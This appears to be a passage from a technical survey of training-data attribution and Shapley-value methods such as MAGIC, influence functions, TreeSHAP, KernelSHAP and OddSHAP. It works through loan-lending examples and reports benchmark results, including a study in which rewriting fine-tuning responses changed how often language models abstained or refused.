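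The derivative is exact, but repeating the run without the 9 changes the loss by only −1.99. Removing a third of the data is too large a change for a straight-line prediction to be accurate. When only a small part of a large data set is removed, MAGIC predicts the outcome of retraining almost perfectly.

To avoid storing the model's state at every training step, an algorithm called REPLAY keeps a few states and recomputes the others when it needs them. Training must be deterministic partly because, with a different order of the data, the recomputed states would belong to another run. Training must also be smooth enough for the derivative to predict the effect of removing data, so many standard routines have to be changed first. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the influence of the data in those steps.

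A single backward pass in MAGIC covers all the training examples but only one query, and it takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one query on a small image classifier, Ilyas and Engstrom found TRAK and EK-FAC 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC, since both must process the whole training set before scoring anything. But their computation hardly increases with more queries, while MAGIC's increases in proportion. A lender might reasonably use MAGIC for one disputed loan refusal, but a thousand refusals would take as much computation as several thousand training runs.

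### Sharing replays between queries

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* by using each replay for many queries at once. Differentiation is linear, so a replay that starts from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients returns the same weighted sum of their influence scores. If two refused applicants have nearly identical influence scores, one replay from the sum of their gradients is almost as informative as two separate replays.

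With 500 queries and 50 replays, the method has to estimate 500 sets of scores from 50 such sums. It estimates each query's scores as the combination of the 50 sums that is closest to them. Finding that combination takes one additional pass forward through training for each replay.

The two versions of the method choose the sums differently. MAGE is designed to minimize the total error over all scores, so it gives more weight to queries with large scores. SPELL gives every query equal importance, which suits the LDS because the LDS is an average over queries. On an image classifier with 500 queries and 100 replays, MAGE had a relative error of 0.16 and an LDS of 0.34, while SPELL had a relative error of 0.78 and an LDS of 0.45. A query with small scores adds little to the total error even if all its scores are wrong, so a low total error doesn't guarantee accurate scores for every query.

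SPELL reduces computation but is much less accurate than replaying each query separately. For the classifier, separate replays for all 500 queries gave an LDS of 0.91, about twice what SPELL achieved with a fifth as many replays. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, separate replays gave 0.995 and SPELL gave 0.55. SPELL still beat replaying 100 of the queries individually and estimating the rest from those, which gave 0.34 for the classifier and 0.41 for the language model.

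### Agreement between methods

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 attribution methods on five tasks and seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Four of the methods use gradients, and one of these includes the Hessian. The others compare texts by the model's internal states, by the output of a separate text-embedding model, or by the words they share.

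Methods from the same family agreed moderately on how to rank the training examples, while methods from different families agreed little. This pattern was similar across models. Low agreement between families is unsurprising because a method that counts shared words is not designed to predict the effect of retraining. The study did not retrain any models to check which rankings were right.

More worryingly, the Hessian-based scores had a negligible rank correlation with scores from plain gradient similarity, even though both methods use gradients. Leaving out the Hessian can therefore produce a completely different list of influential examples. Schoenegger and Roth are more optimistic, because the plain scores could often predict which of two training examples the Hessian-based method would rank higher. But they fitted a separate prediction rule for each query, and each rule could reverse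 the order given by the plain scores. If the plain scores put 80 percent of pairs in the wrong order, reversing them gives 80 percent accuracy. High accuracy alongside a correlation near zero suggests that the two methods agree on some queries and give opposite rankings on others. A user with only the plain scores could not tell which queries those were.

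## Computing Shapley values with many features and the error this adds

Exact Shapley values soon take too long to compute, because each added feature doubles the number of *coalitions*, or groups of known features. Twenty features form about a million coalitions, and fifty form about 10¹⁵. Evaluating all the coalitions of fifty features would take 36 years at a million model outputs per second. Under the marginal rule, each payoff is an average over *background records*, the cases that supply values for the unknown features, so using 100 records multiplies the work by 100.

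### Which models allow exact scores

Linear models avoid the problem because a feature's marginal score is the change in the model's output when the feature is set to its average. Lundberg and Lee call this formula Linear SHAP.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for independent features, computing the scores is essentially as hard as computing the model's average output. The scores add up to the output minus the average, so we can get the average from the scores. To compute the scores from average outputs, we can fix each feature at its actual value with probability q and otherwise draw it at random. The average output is then a weighted sum of the total payoffs of coalitions of each size, with weights that depend only on q. Repeating this for enough values of q gives equations we can solve for these totals. Doing the whole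 procedure once with the scored feature known and once with it unknown gives the totals used in the Shapley formula.

Exact scores are therefore easy to compute for decision trees with independent features, but #P-hard for logistic regression. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. The hardness result applies to explaining the predicted probability. The log-odds are linear in the features, so a lender willing to explain log-odds instead can use Linear SHAP.

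Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, extended these results to other models and value functions. For a sum of decision trees, exact Shapley values can be computed in a manageable amount of time under the baseline and marginal rules, but computing them is hard under the conditional rule when the distribution comes from a data set. When the trees vote and the output is the winning class, computing them is hard under every rule. So a lender can compute exact Shapley values for a boosted-tree model's risk score, but has no fast general method for the final yes-or-no decision. For neural networks, the problem is hard even with a single baseline. These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be much easier.

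### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP is fast because it goes through the leaves of a tree, which hold its predictions, instead of the coalitions. For example, the earlier loan tree predicts a 70 percent risk for applicants who used a broker, 10 percent for direct applicants with a steady income, and 90 percent for direct applicants without one. We compare the refused applicant, who used a broker and has no steady income, with a reference applicant who applied directly and has a steady income.

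If we know only some of her features, we fill in the rest from the reference applicant and see which leaf the mixed case reaches. It reaches the 90 percent leaf only if her income is known and her application route is not. We can treat each leaf as a small game whose value is the leaf's prediction when certain features are known and certain others are unknown, and zero otherwise. If *a* features must be known and *b* must be unknown, the leaf adds its prediction times (*a* − 1)! *b*!/(*a* + *b*)! to the Shapley value of each feature that must be known, and subtracts its prediction times *a*! (*b* − 1)!/(*a* + *b*)! from that of each feature that must be unknown.

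| Leaf | Condition for landing there | Credit to route | Credit to income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker: 70 | Route known | +70 | 0 |
| Direct, steady income: 10 | Neither known | −5 | −5 |
| Direct, no steady income: 90 | Income known, route unknown | −45 | +45 |
| **Total** | | **20** | **40** |

The scores add up to 60, the difference between the two applicants' estimates. Averaging the scores over many reference applicants gives the marginal scores, and adding those up across trees gives the scores for a whole boosted model. The path to a leaf in a tree three levels deep tests at most three features, however many the model has.

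An earlier version of TreeSHAP was meant to compute conditional scores. Van den Broeck and colleagues gave an example where it fails and proved that computing these scores exactly from a data set is #P-hard, so no small correction could make it both exact and fast.

### Sampling joining orders

*Permutation sampling* works for any model. It draws a random order of the features, reveals them one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in the payoff, and averages the credits over many orders. In each order, the credits add up to the model's output minus its average output, so the final scores do too, however few orders the user draws.

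The individual scores are still noisy. In the product model x₁x₂ from earlier, a feature gets 0.25 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second. After 100 random orders, the typical error in its score of 0.375 is 0.0125, and reducing this to 0.00125 takes 10,000 orders. With fifty features, 10,000 orders require computing about half a million payoffs.

A simple improvement is to follow each order with its reverse. One such pair gives the exact score in the product model and in any other model whose interactions involve at most two features, because each of two interacting features comes after the other in one of the two orders.

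### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. It gives every feature a score φ and predicts the payoff of a coalition as the payoff with nothing known plus the scores of the coalition's members. It then chooses the scores that minimize the squared errors of these predictions, with a weight for each coalition of size s:

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

Here C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the scores must add up to the correct total. With 20 features, the weight is 0.05 for a coalition of one feature and about 0.000001 for a coalition of ten.

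These weights look arbitrary, but they follow from comparing two features, i and j. At the best fit, shifting a little credit from j to i can't reduce the error. Coalitions with both features or neither don't matter for this shift. The others come in pairs, T with i added and T with j added, where T contains neither. The best fit therefore sets φᵢ − φⱼ to a weighted average of

v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j})

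over all such groups T. In the Shapley formula, the difference between two features' values is an average of the same quantity, with weights proportional to |T|! (n − |T| − 2)!. Putting s = |T| + 1 into the KernelSHAP weight gives the same proportions. So all the differences between scores match the Shapley values, as does their total, and the scores must be the Shapley values.

This holds if the regression includes every coalition. In practice KernelSHAP samples coalitions, so its scores are estimates. Its advantage is that it uses every payoff to estimate every score.

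FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the same regression to train a neural network that outputs the scores directly. Each training step draws an input and a coalition, then adjusts the network so that the scores of the coalition's members add up to their payoff. Training requires no true Shapley values. The trained network explains a new case in one pass, which suits a lender with a million decisions to explain. But more computation on one applicant's case no longer reduces the error in her scores. The error may also be largest for unusual applicants, since training included few like them.

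### OddSHAP

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing helps and use the explanation to build a better estimator. They split each coalition's payoff into an odd part, which is half the difference between its payoff and that of its complement (all the other features), and an even part, which is half their sum. Only the odd part affects Shapley values. If a feature joins a coalition S in one order, it joins the other features outside S in the reverse order. Averaging the two contributions leaves only differences between coalitions and their complements.

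In the product model, the payoffs are 0.25 with nothing known, 0.5 with either feature known and 1 with both. The odd parts are −0.375 with nothing known, 0 with either feature known and 0.375 with both. Each feature adds 0.375 to the odd part whether it comes first or second, so the odd part has no interaction and an additive fit to it is exact.

OddSHAP samples coalitions together with their complements and fits boosted trees to the payoffs. It uses the trees to find the largest interactions among odd numbers of features, such as three or five. It then includes these interactions in a regression like KernelSHAP's, with about ten sampled coalitions per unknown. If there are too few samples even for the single features, it returns the trees' Shapley values, which TreeSHAP can compute.

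The table shows mean squared errors with roughly 100 payoffs per feature. LeverageSHAP is an improved version of KernelSHAP, and RegressionMSR fits boosted trees and then corrects for their errors. Errors are comparable only within a row.

| Model and data | Features | Payoffs | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, film reviews | 14 | 1,440 | 0.00062 | 0.000077 | 0.000031 | 0.000046 |
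| Boosted trees, breast tumors | 30 | 2,281 | 0.00011 | 0.000032 | 0.00030 | 0.0000042 |
| Boosted trees, health survey | 79 | 5,864 | 0.0035 | 0.00062 | 0.00024 | 0.000058 |
| Boosted trees, crime | 101 | 11,126 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over eight such tests, but six of them used boosted-tree models, for which TreeSHAP can compute the true scores. OddSHAP also uses boosted trees to find interactions, so these six tests probably favor it. RegressionMSR was slightly better on the two neural networks, which had 14 and 16 features. A method that assumes no interactions among five or more features was about seven times more accurate than OddSHAP on the tumor data, but about 35 times less accurate on the film reviews.

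### Verified SHAP

An estimate for a large neural network is hard to check because nobody has the true scores. For each true score, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, compute an interval guaranteed to contain it. They use methods from neural network verification, which proves limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs at once.

The algorithm starts with all coalitions in one set and calculates limits on how much a feature can add to any of them. This first interval is usually too wide to be useful, so the algorithm splits the set in two, according to whether some other feature is known, and calculates new limits for each half. If each half has half of the Shapley weight, and the feature adds between 0.1 and 0.3 in one and exactly 0.2 in the other, its score is between 0.15 and 0.25. The algorithm keeps splitting the sets that contribute most to the remaining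 uncertainty. For a linear model, the first interval is exact. For a network that is linear over large regions, a few splits can determine the feature's contributions to a huge number of coalitions.

Boetius and colleagues compared Verified SHAP with a program that evaluates every coalition, using 100 background records. The program was faster with 16 and 20 features but ran out of memory beyond that. Verified SHAP took a median of 133 seconds to compute exact scores for a network with 23 features that predicts credit defaults, and 316 seconds for one with 25 features. With 60 features, it took 13 seconds to compute every score to within 10 percent of the network's output. This is a loose bound, because scores that divide one output among 60 features are often far smaller than 10 percent of it. On three data sets with 28, 56 and 58 features, Verified SHAP found no tight bounds.

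The tabular networks were also small, with at most three hidden layers of 64 neurons in the main comparison. In a separate test on mushroom data, runtime grew only in proportion to network size, but those networks probably all learned similar, simple rules. Verified SHAP is still far from handling large language models. It is more immediately useful for testing estimators on networks that were previously too big for exact scores. On these networks, LeverageSHAP beat KernelSHAP, while the tree-based version of RegressionMSR did well on some data sets and badly on others. Tests on tree models had not shown this inconsistency.

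### The tokens of a prompt

A prompt to a language model can have thousands of tokens, and computing each payoff requires running the model. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) applies KernelSHAP to models that take both text and images, treating the tokens as players. With 2,000 tokens, the KernelSHAP weights would make about 22 percent of the sampled coalitions keep 20 tokens or fewer, so the scores would depend heavily on how the model handles an almost blank prompt.

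One response is to look for the few groups of words that matter. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use an error-correcting code to choose which words to hide, so that the pattern of changes in the output identifies the important groups. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the method finds that "never" and "fails" affect the output as a pair, which single-word scores can't show. SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs, but it needs around 20,000 runs of the model even for 100 inputs.

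Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of model runs about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of words matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too, a pattern that boosted trees learn well. ProxySPEX hides random sets of words, fits trees to the model's outputs, extracts the interactions from the trees and uses a formula to convert them to Shapley values. The settings they tested would still take between 9,000 and 37,000 runs for a 512-word text.

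These Shapley values are exact for the trees but not for the language model. On the 14-token film reviews, Fumagalli and colleagues found that tree-only estimates of this kind had about eight times the squared error of OddSHAP. Butler and colleagues judge methods by how well they predict the output when random words are missing, and report that SHAP does worse on this test than always guessing the average. However, Banzhaf values give the best additive prediction when words are hidden this way, so even exact Shapley values could do badly, and the result doesn't show that the SHAP scores were inaccurate.

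*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes TokenShapley, a method that does not hide any words. It compares the model's internal state at each generated token with its states at the context tokens, and computes Shapley values for a nearest-neighbor predictor built from these states. This takes much less computation, but the values explain the nearest-neighbor predictor rather than the effect of removing words.

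Language models also often choose their words at random, so the same coalition can have a different payoff each time the model runs. Suppose there are two players, and x₁ alone has a payoff of 0.5 when we score x₁ but 0.6 when we run the model again to score x₂. The sum of the scores is then off by 0.05. *llmSHAP* (2025) recommends storing one answer per coalition if the axioms have to hold exactly, but warns that this makes the model look less random than it is. Averaging several answers reduces the noise, but the scores still don't add up exactly to the correct total.

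### Different explanations of the same prediction

Hwang, Lee and colleagues measured how much this sampling affects what a reader sees in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (January 2026). They explained the same predictions of the same trained models five times, drawing 100 new background records each time.

In one example from German credit data, a model gave an applicant a 94 percent chance of being a bad risk. In one of five runs, the three main features were credit amount, existing credits and loan length. In another, they were savings, checking account status and credit history. This was an extreme case. For the median applicant in the data set, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

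Disagreement was more common in Give Me Some Credit, a larger credit data set with ten features. For a transformer model, two runs gave different leading features 42.9 percent of the time, and the leading feature varied across the five runs for 67.7 percent of applicants, compared with 8.1 percent on the German data. The scores usually changed little, but many were so close together that a small error was enough to reorder them, even for confident predictions.

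Some of Hwang and colleagues' results nearly isolate the variation due to background sampling, though they give no single figure for its share because they could not always control the sampling of coalitions separately. The Give Me Some Credit data set has ten features and therefore 1,024 coalitions, which is exactly the budget they used, so nearly all the disagreement there should come from the background records. The top three features differed between runs in 49 percent of comparisons with 100 background records and in 19 percent with 1,600. In a diabetes data set with eight features, using all 313 training records as background reduced the disagreement to about zero.

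The German data have 16 features and therefore 65,536 coalitions, far more than the budget of 1,024. Even with all 790 training records as background, the top three features differed in about 9 to 13 percent of comparisons for the neural networks. This remaining disagreement must come largely from sampling coalitions. Coalition sampling and an insufficient background therefore both add error, but with ten features or fewer the background is the main problem.

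Agreement between runs does not prove that the scores are right. Replacing the records with the centers of 100 clusters made the runs far more consistent, but it also changed the value function. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features then differed from those computed with the full training data in 89 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent when the records were chosen at random. A lender that wants stable reasons for a refusal is better off using more real records, or TreeSHAP if the model allows it.

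### Scores for training examples

When the players are training examples, each payoff requires training a model. Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm, *truncated Monte Carlo*, puts the examples in a random order, retrains as it adds them one by one, and credits each with the change in performance. Once performance is close to that of a model trained on the full data set, it stops and gives the remaining examples zero for that order. It repeats this with new orders.

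Truncation avoids most of the training runs if a small part of the data is enough for good performance. It also adds a small bias, because the skipped examples might have slightly raised or lowered performance. With 40,000 old loans, stopping after a tenth of them still takes 4,000 training runs per order, and one order gives only a very noisy score.

Nearest-neighbor models are an exception, because sorting the examples by distance from the query gives exact scores. Suppose the three examples, from nearest to farthest, have the right label, the wrong label and the right label. The farthest affects the answer only if it is added first, so it scores 1/3. Working inwards gives −1/6 for the middle example and 5/6 for the nearest, and the three scores add up to 1. TokenShapley uses the same kind of calculation.

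For large models, *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2025), by Jiachen Wang and colleagues, computes Shapley values at each training step and adds them up over the whole run. The players are the examples in the current batch, and a subset's payoff is how much a step using only that subset would reduce the query's loss. For a small step, this reduction is nearly the sum of each example's separate effect, so an example's Shapley value is approximately the step size times the dot product of its gradient with the query's gradient. The method can calculate these dot products during ordinary training without storing each example's gradient, provided the user has chosen the queries in advance.

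The earlier run on 1, 2 and 9, which moved the fit from 0 to 2 and then to 3, shows how much the approximation can matter. For a query at 1, the first step moved toward the query but overshot it, and the second moved further away. The simple version attributes to the 9 a loss reduction of 1.5 in the first step and an increase of 1.17 in the second, so the 9 appears slightly helpful. A second-order version, which includes the curvature of the loss, accounts for the overshoot and attributes to the 9 a net increase of 1.75. Real training uses much smaller steps, so the simple version's error is usually smaller.

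Even the second-order version doesn't estimate the original Data Shapley value. It starts every step from the parameters that the run had reached, and never uses a model trained from scratch on a small group of examples. The score therefore describes one trained model, not the training procedure in general. It also includes only the immediate effect of each step on the query's loss, and leaves out how that step changed the rest of training. In the example, repeating the run without the 9 lowers the final loss by 1.99, not 1.75. The score also depends on the order of the data. If two identical loans appear at different times, the earlier one may get more credit because the model still had more to learn.

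## Tests that remove training data and retrain

The most direct test of influence scores is to remove some training data, retrain the model, and compare the actual change in the query's loss with the predicted change. The amount of data removed and the retraining method determine what this comparison can show.

### One example, a random subset or a chosen group

The most direct way to test an example's score is to remove that example and retrain, but the effect is usually tiny compared with the randomness of training. Suppose a lender trains a model on 10,000 old loans. Removing any one loan typically changes the query's loss by 0.001, up or down, while the loss varies by about 0.05 between training runs on the same data. The lender would have to average 2,500 runs just to reduce the noise to the size of the effect.

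If the lender removes many loans at random, their effects partly cancel, but the total still grows with the square root of the number removed. The total effect varies by about 0.01 across random removals of 100 loans and by about 0.05 across random halves of the file, and the latter is as large as the noise in a single run. Removing subsets therefore gives a clearer signal than removing single loans, but provides less information about any particular loan.

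Removing a group of training examples whose effects all have the same sign gives the strongest signal. If the effects are normally distributed, the 100 most helpful loans have a total effect of about 0.27. A change this large is easy to detect, but it also makes a linear prediction unreliable.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, tested their method on a small language model trained on literary texts. For each of four generated texts, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked training passages, at most 0.6 percent of the data, and retrained the model from scratch. The loss on the generated texts was higher when they chose passages using their own method's rankings than when they used those of three other methods, including one that matches words. This suggests that their method found more important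 passages for these four texts, but the experiment didn't test whether any method can predict how much the loss will rise.

The LDS uses random subsets. Suppose six old loans, A to F, have scores of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.3, and the lender retrains five times, leaving out two loans each time. The predicted change for each retraining is the sum of the scores of the two omitted loans.

| Loans removed | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
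|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| B and D | 0.2 | 0.04 | 2 | 4 |
| A and F | 0.1 | 0.12 | 3 | 2 |
| C and E | 0 | 0.06 | 4 | 3 |
| D and F | −0.3 | −0.10 | 5 | 5 |

The ranks differ by 0, 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the squares add up to 6. With n removals, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. If a different random seed had swapped the actual changes of 0.04 and 0.06, the correlation would have been 0.9, so a real test needs many more removals.

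### The fragility dispute

The first results for neural networks came from removing single training examples. Koh and Liang first tested logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They chose a test image that the model had misclassified and removed, one at a time, the 500 training images with the largest scores. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They then removed the 100 highest-scoring images in the same way for a neural network with 2,616 parameters. The predicted and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, even though the network had not finished training. After each removal, they continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps rather than retraining from scratch.

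In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested how well influence functions predict the effect of removing large groups of training examples. Across many kinds of groups and several real data sets, the predicted effects correlated surprisingly well with the actual effects, even when the predictions were far off in size. A lender could therefore use the scores to judge which of two branches' records affects a model more, but not how much the model would change without them. The paper also showed theoretically that the correlation depends on properties of the data and need not hold in general, so even the ranking of the two branches isn't guaranteed to be right.

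In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) repeated the single-example test on larger networks, also retraining from the already trained parameters. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes for images of digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). It lists the networks roughly from smallest to deepest, with results for the query with the highest loss and a query with a median loss.

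| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, median loss | Photographs, highest loss | Photographs, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each figure comes from one query and 40 removals. With so few removals, two unrelated rankings typically have a correlation of about 0.16, positive or negative, so small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. The drop from 0.87 to 0.22 is too large for chance to explain.

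For the small network, the scores predicted the effects of the top-ranked training images well, but were much less accurate for images at the 30th percentile of the scores. Koh and Liang had tested only top-ranked images, where the method works best.

Basu and colleagues also examined *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters. For a tiny network trained on a data set of 150 iris flowers, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Weight decay did not always help, however. Three of the five networks trained on photographs did better without it when tested on the highest-loss query.

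Basu and colleagues found that removing single examples had limits as a test on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs. The correlations for two queries were below 0.15. When they continued training for the same length of time without removing anything, the loss on one query fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066, so extra training alone could outweigh the effect of removing one photograph. They suggested removing groups of photographs instead.

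Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argued that the design of these tests may have caused much of the apparent fragility. They repeated the iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of network size. They also objected to continuing training from the trained parameters. When they did this with a network trained on digits, the query's loss jumped, which suggests that the network was leaving its original minimum. They also objected that one example carries little weight in a large data set, about 1/150 for the irises but only 1/60,000 for the digits.

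In their iris experiment, Epifano and colleagues computed influence only for the network's last layer and retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers frozen, fitting the last one is much like logistic regression, for which influence functions were already known to work. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when all the layers of a deeper network can change. On larger image networks, the correlations they measured fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

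They conclude that, because the tests are flawed, there is no evidence that the explanations are inaccurate. This holds for ImageNet, where the retraining results were mostly noise. But Basu and colleagues trained the iris networks on all the data at every step and started each retraining from the same parameters, so randomness in training can't explain the correlation of 0.51. The scores failed to predict the results of that retraining, perhaps because, as Bae and colleagues later argued, influence functions estimate a different quantity. Either way, deleting the single most influential example is unlikely to change a large network's behavior much.

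### Predictions with the randomness fixed

Ilyas and Engstrom eliminated the noise from the comparison by keeping the starting parameters and data order fixed. In April 2025 they reported results for MAGIC, their single-model method. For an image classifier trained on the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10, they removed a random 1 percent at a time. MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods.

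They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, on instructions paired with answers. With 1 percent of these pairs removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size. Those of TRAK and EK-FAC were the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to show them on the same plot. With predictions of the right size, a lender could tell how far the estimated risk would move without a batch of records, as well as whether that batch matters more than another.

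MAGIC's LDS falls as the removals grow from 1 percent toward 20 percent of the data, because its linear predictions get worse further from the full data set. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that the near-perfect scores for small removals make MAGIC in some sense the best possible linear predictor. This is convincing only near the full data set, because a linear predictor fitted to the results of actual 20 percent removals might do better for removals of that size.

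The figures of 0.96 and 0.97 show that MAGIC can predict how the same training run would have turned out without certain examples, but they don't measure how well it predicts a run with a new random seed. To predict such a run, a lender would need to average MAGIC's scores over several runs, which multiplies the computation. Fixing the seed also makes the comparison with earlier methods somewhat uneven, because TRAK and EK-FAC do not follow the path of the run that the test repeats.

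The main limitation of the LDS as a guide to changing a model's behavior is that it tests random removals. Someone who wants to weaken a behavior would remove the examples that support it most, and their effects would add up instead of partly canceling. In the invented loan file, the 100 most helpful loans had a total effect about 27 times as large as a typical random 100. Removing even a small chosen group could therefore push the model as far as removing a much larger random group, into the range where MAGIC's predictions get worse. Gemma's results also cover only the fine-tuning data, so they don't test the effect of removing text from its original training.

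### Errors that build up during training

MAGIC's derivative accounts for the *optimizer*, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Many other methods that follow the training run assume a simpler optimizer than the one the model used. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) measured how much this simplification matters.

One test compared predictions with the effect of leaving one example out of a single training step while keeping the data in every other step the same. This is a narrower change than deleting the example from the training set. If a model sees each example three times during training, the other two appearances remain.

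Deng and colleagues divide the error into three parts. The first comes from a formula that doesn't match the training procedure. The mismatch is mainly that the formula assumes stochastic gradient descent (SGD), while the model was trained with AdamW, now the standard optimizer. Under SGD, doubling the gradient doubles the step. AdamW carries over part of earlier gradients and divides each parameter's step by the typical recent size of its gradient, so removing an example also changes the scale of later steps. The second part comes from approximations in the calculation. The third comes from rounding and hardware, and they found it to be small.

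The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects for a formula that assumes SGD and for a new formula, AdamW-influence. The *learning rate* sets the size of the training steps.

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
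| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the influence estimate to the optimizer improved the predictions in every case, but they were still poor at the highest learning rate on the digits. Each training step after the removal adds some error, and larger steps add more. Near the end of training on the digits, when few steps remained, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested.

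The best result for Llama warrants some caution. Training on 512 examples in batches of eight takes only 64 steps, but the learning rate rises gradually over the first 100, so the run ended before the rate reached even the tiny value in the table. The model can hardly have changed, which makes a linear prediction much easier.

Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the straight-line approximation, but their total also includes error from replacing each step's Hessian with products of gradients. MAGIC, which uses a straight-line approximation without this shortcut, predicted the effects of small removals almost perfectly. This suggests that the straight-line approximation may not be the main problem, although the tests differ in other ways, including MAGIC's need for a specially smoothed training routine.

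They then used the scores to choose training data, keeping the examples in each batch that the scores predicted would most reduce the loss on held-out data a set number of steps later. For a small network trained on digits, the best number of steps was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Predicting further ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds more error. In four tests, choosing data during training matched or beat scoring the data over a complete run and then retraining on the best examples. Recomputing influence scores as training proceeds is therefore usually the better way to steer a model, although scores from a complete run can still work well when training is short or the learning rate is low.

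### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried to make language models abstain more often, meaning decline to answer when a question has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They fine-tuned four models with one to seven billion parameters on 64,000 instructions with responses. For each model, they used EK-FAC to find the 1,600 examples that should encourage abstention most and the 1,600 that should discourage it most, each set 2.5 percent of the data.

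They then retrained each model after deleting one of these sets, doubling its weight, or rewriting its responses. Rewriting kept the instructions but replaced every response with either a stock statement that the model could not answer or a stock promise to comply. They made the same changes to random sets of examples for comparison and kept the order of the training data fixed.

Deleting or upweighting the selected examples did not reliably work better than doing the same to random ones, and sometimes moved the model in the wrong direction. Using more examples or a different weight produced no consistent trend. Rewriting responses had much larger effects in the intended direction, which generally grew with the number of rewritten examples. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after training responses were rewritten to encourage abstention.

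| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Encouraging examples rewritten | Discouraging examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The success of rewriting shows that the scores are good at finding examples worth editing, but it doesn't confirm their predictions. An influence score predicts the effect of giving the original response slightly more or less weight in training, whereas rewriting replaces that response. One example with a high encouraging score asked for the social security number of Alice from *Alice in Wonderland*, and its response already declined to give one. An example with a discouraging score asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and its response compared them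 anyway. Rewriting the second response reverses what it teaches, while rewriting the first changes much less. This may be why rewriting the discouraging examples worked better in three of the four models.

The failure of deletion and upweighting is more direct evidence against the scores, but it has other possible explanations. The scores predict how likely the model is to produce 300 reference answers that abstain, whereas the test measures how often another language model classifies the model's responses as abstentions. A model could assign somewhat more probability to abstaining and still answer. Deleting 1,600 examples also leaves 62,400 others, some of which may train the model to behave the same way.

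Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried to change how often OLMo2-7B refused dangerous requests. The unmodified model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a safety test on which higher scores are better. Deleting the examples that should encourage refusal lowered the score to 0.825, but deleting those that should discourage it also lowered it to 0.825, and deleting random examples lowered it further, to 0.806. Rewriting the encouraging examples so that they complied with requests lowered the score to 0.416, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.631.

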